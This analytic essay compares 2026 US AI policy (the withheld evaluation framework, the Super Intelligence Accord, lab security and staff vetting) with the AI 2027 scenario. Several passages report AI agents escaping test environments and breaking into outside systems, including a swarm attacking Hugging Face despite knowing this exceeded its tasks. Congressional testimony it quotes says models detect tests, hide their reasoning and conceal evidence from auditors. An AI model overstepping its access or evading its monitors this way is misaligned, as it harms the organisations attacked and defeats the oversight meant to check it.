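While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June Altman announced the limited release, calling it "bad news". The company released the model widely on 9 July.

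The administration denied that it had given permission. "No such permission is required or granted," a White House official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), pointing to the June order. But just over a week earlier, Lutnick had written that his office worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

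In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for the government and private companies to find and fix software vulnerabilities. CNBC, citing two sources, reported on 17 July that the administration was also taking over decisions about who could use the most powerful models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen those of Daybreak, a similar programme. One person said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of clearing companies for access to new models, and that the labs would need explicit approval for each partner. A White House official replied that all testing and meetings were "voluntary" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

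Later coverage adds little to CNBC's anonymous sources. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), for example, relies on CNBC's report. Earlier written statements from Lutnick and Anthropic are stronger evidence. Lutnick approved particular partners for Mythos 5 on 26 June. On 30 June, after the export controls had ended, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on extending Mythos 5 to the rest of its Glasswing partners at home and abroad. Officials therefore kept a say over who could use the model after the legal order ended. It is less clear whether they could have refused a partner that Anthropic insisted on, and the White House's denial concerns that power.

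*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the distinction hardly matters because no lab can treat a request as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. It accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but warns that secret approvals invite abuse. For example, a president could let his own party use a new model before an election and deny it to the other party. The think tank does not allege that this has happened.

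Companies that wanted access had more practical complaints. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described places in the "trusted partner" programme as among the most sought-after in corporate America. Sacks, who had defended the June order, now worried about the downsides of such rules. He wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race," when the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

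No step in AI 2027 closely matches this kind of control. In the scenario, OpenBrain chooses to keep its best models to itself. Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to sell theirs, so the government could affect them by deciding when and to whom they could release a model.

### The undisclosed framework

In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into another company's systems. Within days, Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported two bills in Congress. One would let federal authorities halt AI models. The other, from a bipartisan group of six House members, would require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

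On 4 August the White House went through its draft framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies. The June order had set a deadline at the start of August, so the framework was due regardless of the incident. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House would share the details only with companies that might take part.

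Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites sources who described some of the framework's contents. The framework applies to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. It exempts open models, which anyone can download. Officials from several agencies would review a model for 30 days, during which the company would limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it.

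Those security measures resemble the requirements that the president adds to OpenBrain's contract in February 2027, but they are voluntary and last for a month. The administration also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. That leaves out AI 2027's main concern, which is a lab using a model internally for months before any customer sees it. In the scenario, OpenBrain's promise to Britain's AI Security Institute fails for the same reason.

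Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objected that the government could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Tucker reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) that lawmakers attacked the strategy as "ad-hoc". Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, had already complained in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) of "far too much confusion" for the country and the labs. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information. Anthropic had objected on similar grounds in June. It thought the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law, with clear, public rules.

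The administration's defenders told KEYT that it was trying to stay flexible because fixed rules could soon be out of date. A White House official said only that it "continues to work with industry stakeholders" on implementing the framework. That is a fair reason not to write detailed rules into law, but the government could publish a framework and still revise it every few months. Semafor offered a simpler explanation for the secrecy, that officials had not yet worked out much worth hiding, which is consistent with the missing definitions. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

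## Voluntary commitments, lab security and staff vetting up to December 2026

Unlike the August framework, the White House's next agreement with the labs was public. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI, and Trump posted the text online. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (which the White House later listed as SpaceX) and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that a company training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

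1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. These cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
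4. An independent committee of the board of directors that hears from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on their findings.

The wording about computer systems followed several disclosures by AI companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

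The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves, though the Accord's text leaves room for later laws. In Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei calls it only "a start", while David Sacks, by then an AI adviser to Trump, credits the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety.

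The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, handles the government's side. Emil Michael of the Pentagon is one of its vice chairs. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force also asked the president's science advisers to report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

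On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor hired on 31 December could not examine much in a month, so the first board reviews will probably rely on what the companies report about themselves.

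The fourth layer sounds like OpenBrain's Oversight Committee, but different people sit on it and it has less power over a model:

| | Oversight Committee in AI 2027 | Board committee under the Accord | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Company leaders and government employees | Independent directors of the company | Government officials |
| Basis of its authority | OpenBrain's defence contract | A voluntary pledge and the company's own rules | The president |
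| Power over a model | Can vote to stop using it | Can press for fixes, with no agreed rule on when to halt a model | None under the Accord, though members' departments have powers of their own |

No official has a vote inside a real lab, but the Accord covers six companies, whereas the scenario's committee runs one. The Accord also provides for outside auditors. They could help with a weakness of the fictional committee, whose members depend on OpenBrain's AI for information about what is happening. The government gets no shares under the Accord, although Axios (2026) reported in June that the administration was tentatively considering equity stakes in AI labs.

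### The pressure behind the pledges

The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reported that Michael vowed in an October interview to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government. His threat makes it harder to regard the commitments as purely voluntary. Every signatory had seen in June how quickly an export order could take a product off the market. Michael was not announcing a policy, and Trump's own message was that the companies should police themselves. But a lab deciding whether to refuse a request would have to consider what Michael might do as well as what Trump had said.

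Trump had already made one lesson of the Anthropic dispute into general policy. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, he directed national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, and exceptions can last no more than a year. Unlike an export order, these terms can be avoided by a lab that gives up government business. Trump also criticised dependence on single vendors and called for the rapid adoption of models from several.

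Amodei wanted Congress to set the government's powers in law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. It also suggests that a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause, but Anthropic delayed training its own next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Evaluators inside the labs and a power to block training would resemble the Oversight Committee much more closely than anything in the Accord does.

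*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the proposals met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. The charge isn't absurd, because Anthropic can afford testing and paperwork that might put a smaller rival out of business. But a waiting period would most affect whichever lab had the strongest model, and that has often been Anthropic.

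An earlier bill gives Sacks's charge more support. Anthropic had circulated it confidentially in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic promised to rewrite. Safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress.

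Under the court test, officials in June would have had to persuade a judge before they could stop Fable 5. They would probably have failed if Anthropic was right that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The bill would therefore have given the government a new legal power narrower than the one it was already using, at least if Congress also stopped officials from going back to export controls.

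### Security inside the labs

In AI 2027, the government tightens security at OpenBrain by contract, whereas the real government has mostly offered help. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 covered cybersecurity and export controls, but its clear message, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), was that regulation must not stifle innovation. The June 2026 memorandum gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. Agencies may share intelligence about threats, attack a lab's systems to test them, improve datacentre security, and help vet staff. The memorandum also called for baseline security practices at the government's own national security bodies, but not at the labs. The published policy therefore contains no general requirement that a lab protect its model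 weights or algorithmic secrets to a particular standard.

In the scenario, serving military and intelligence personnel join OpenBrain's security team after China steals Agent-2. The labs have instead hired former officials. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI's hires for such work rose from nine to 22 in a year, according to figures from the data company Revelio Labs in Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Anthropic appointed a former deputy director of the CIA to an advisory council in 2025.

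In Constantin (2026), *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, the head of the security firm Strider says foreign states now target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Former spies bring useful skills and contacts, but they answer to the lab's executives, and Huxiu notes that security teams cannot veto executives' decisions. A serving officer in OpenBrain's offices would also report to the government, so the scenario's arrangement, unlike the real one, is a step towards government control.

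OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. On 13 October the Justice Department announced that federal agents had arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who worked there as an engineer, and charged him with installing it. A court filing alleges that he also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. In AI 2027, the spy who gets through the clearance checks is also not Chinese.

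AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites five people who describe warnings that began before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in one huge repository, where anyone with access could read the technical details of projects unrelated to their work. Its size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but they can now use an AI agent to search it. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that the repository does not contain model weights and that the company keeps much of its most sensitive work separately, under strict access controls. One source said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

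Dean expected OpenBrain to reach security level 3 by December 2026, enough to protect against disgruntled insiders. A recorder in a meeting room is weak evidence of how well OpenAI guards its weights, and the company did find it. The code store is more relevant to Dean's forecast that the number of employees with access to the newest secrets would fall from 2,000 to 300 by April 2027. To make that cut, a lab organised like OpenAI would have to undo years of open working habits in a few months while racing its competitors.

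China's interest in American models may also be more complicated than the scenario implies. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a congressional commission in April that Beijing had restricted purchases of American chips and banned American models, while still working to acquire expertise, hardware and models. It had tempted some researchers to China and coerced others. A leak of Anthropic's code that spring also revealed a routine for poisoning models built to copy Claude. Fear of a hidden trap gives a thief some reason to hesitate, but probably not enough to give up on a model that could change the balance of power. Distillation, which means copying a model through its answers, requires no break-in, and Trump's memorandum lists preventing it as a goal of the security partnerships.

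### Clearances and foreign staff

No general federal rule requires the people who build frontier models to hold a security clearance. Staff need one to see classified information, so labs have cleared employees for government projects. Some other jobs also require one. OpenAI's advertisement for a senior security investigator, described by Huxiu, asks for a US clearance and at least eight years' experience. In early 2024 the company was advertising for a less senior insider-risk investigator with three years' experience. OpenBrain's contract in AI 2027 is much broader, because it requires a clearance for all work on the company's models, whether or not the project is classified.

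Trump's memorandum provides for a classified annex that could contain stricter measures. A secret rule requiring employees to have security clearances is unlikely, however, since hundreds or thousands of them would have to apply and some would lose their jobs, which would be hard to hide.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites a report that officials had considered a blunter measure, barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, but dropped it from the June executive order after the industry objected. The export order to Anthropic then briefly had much the same effect at that company. Such a ban would set back research at US labs, since by one estimate about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. A clearance rule would also set a lab back much more today than in the scenario, where Agent-3 does much of the research,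 and the setback will shrink as AI takes over more of that work.

Just Security proposes basing the strictness of the checks on what an employee could do. Most foreign staff would need only a check of immigration status and government watch lists. Those who use unreleased models, or test them for dangerous abilities, would also have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could move raw model weights or switch off safeguards would face continued monitoring and checks closer to those for a government clearance.

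A California law can hinder staff vetting because it lets job candidates ask for a copy of an outside investigator's report. A specialist in economic espionage told senators that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, since a company can't safely show a suspected spy what it has found. Just Security proposes that the government keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation about access. Few labs would ignore such a recommendation, so officials could influence who works on the best models without needing a clearance rule or a contract like OpenBrain's. A rejected employee might never learn the reason.

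### Who knew about the cryptography findings

AI 2027 forecasts that the government and the leading lab will keep the best models and the government's role largely hidden from the public. By late 2026, officials were keeping their own procedures more secret than the labs' results. The White House had not published its August framework, and the June executive order had called for classified tests of models' hacking ability.

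In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, each testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. On 3 December the White House said that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as The Jerusalem Post reported. On 5 December the companies announced the findings to the public in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), but named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

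The public therefore learned that unreleased models could do this, but did not learn enough to repeat it. There are good reasons to withhold a method for breaking encryption, so this secrecy is weak evidence that the labs or the government would hide other abilities.

The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the US briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. In the scenario, by contrast, the British government knows nothing of what OpenBrain's best model can do. Still, the US has obvious reasons to warn an ally whose networks hold secrets it has shared. Telling Britain about one result is also easier than letting its AI Security Institute test the model behind it, which OpenBrain promised but failed to do in the scenario.

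Leaks have also come earlier than AI 2027 forecast. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the Accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In AI 2027, the leak to the same newspaper comes in October 2027. An alarmed public and Congress may therefore have more time to influence the outcome than Alexander feared, although a leak about past incidents reveals little about the model a lab is training now.

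### Kokotajlo's advice to the Senate

On 30 September, the day after the signing, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards superintelligence by automating AI research (Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He said that AI already wrote almost all the code at such companies, and gave about a 50% chance that it would do the whole research process by the end of 2028. People would then resemble the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, he said, and would depend on the AIs' explanations to know what was going on.

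Kokotajlo gave three reasons why misaligned AI would become harder to detect. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, their written reasoning reveals less of their actual reasoning, and they are becoming good enough at hacking to hide evidence of what they have done. All three would make the Accord auditors' work harder. He pointed to the roughly 1,000 AI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and they had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests.

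His first recommendation was much greater transparency. He said there had been several such "rogue swarms", and that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's internal systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, could investigate only one of the incidents and had six days on the premises. OpenAI, rather than the government, controlled what outsiders could learn in this case.

Kokotajlo also recommended moving computing power away from automating AI research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for AI research and development. He suggested 10% as an example, a fifth of the current share. If a lab's total computing power grew fourfold a year, the amount used for research would return to its current level in about 14 months. The freed capacity could go to safety work and to customers, whose prices would fall. The Defense Production Act plan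 in AI 2027 is meant to speed up the leading lab, whereas Kokotajlo wants both leading labs to slow down.

Amodei, Altman and Musk had all endorsed slowing down, but Kokotajlo told the senators that they had not yet meaningfully done so and that "the US government should intervene". He said that a real slowdown could be distinguished from regulatory capture because progress towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI would visibly slow. The deadlines that the companies accepted on 3 December do not limit how much computing power they use for automated research.
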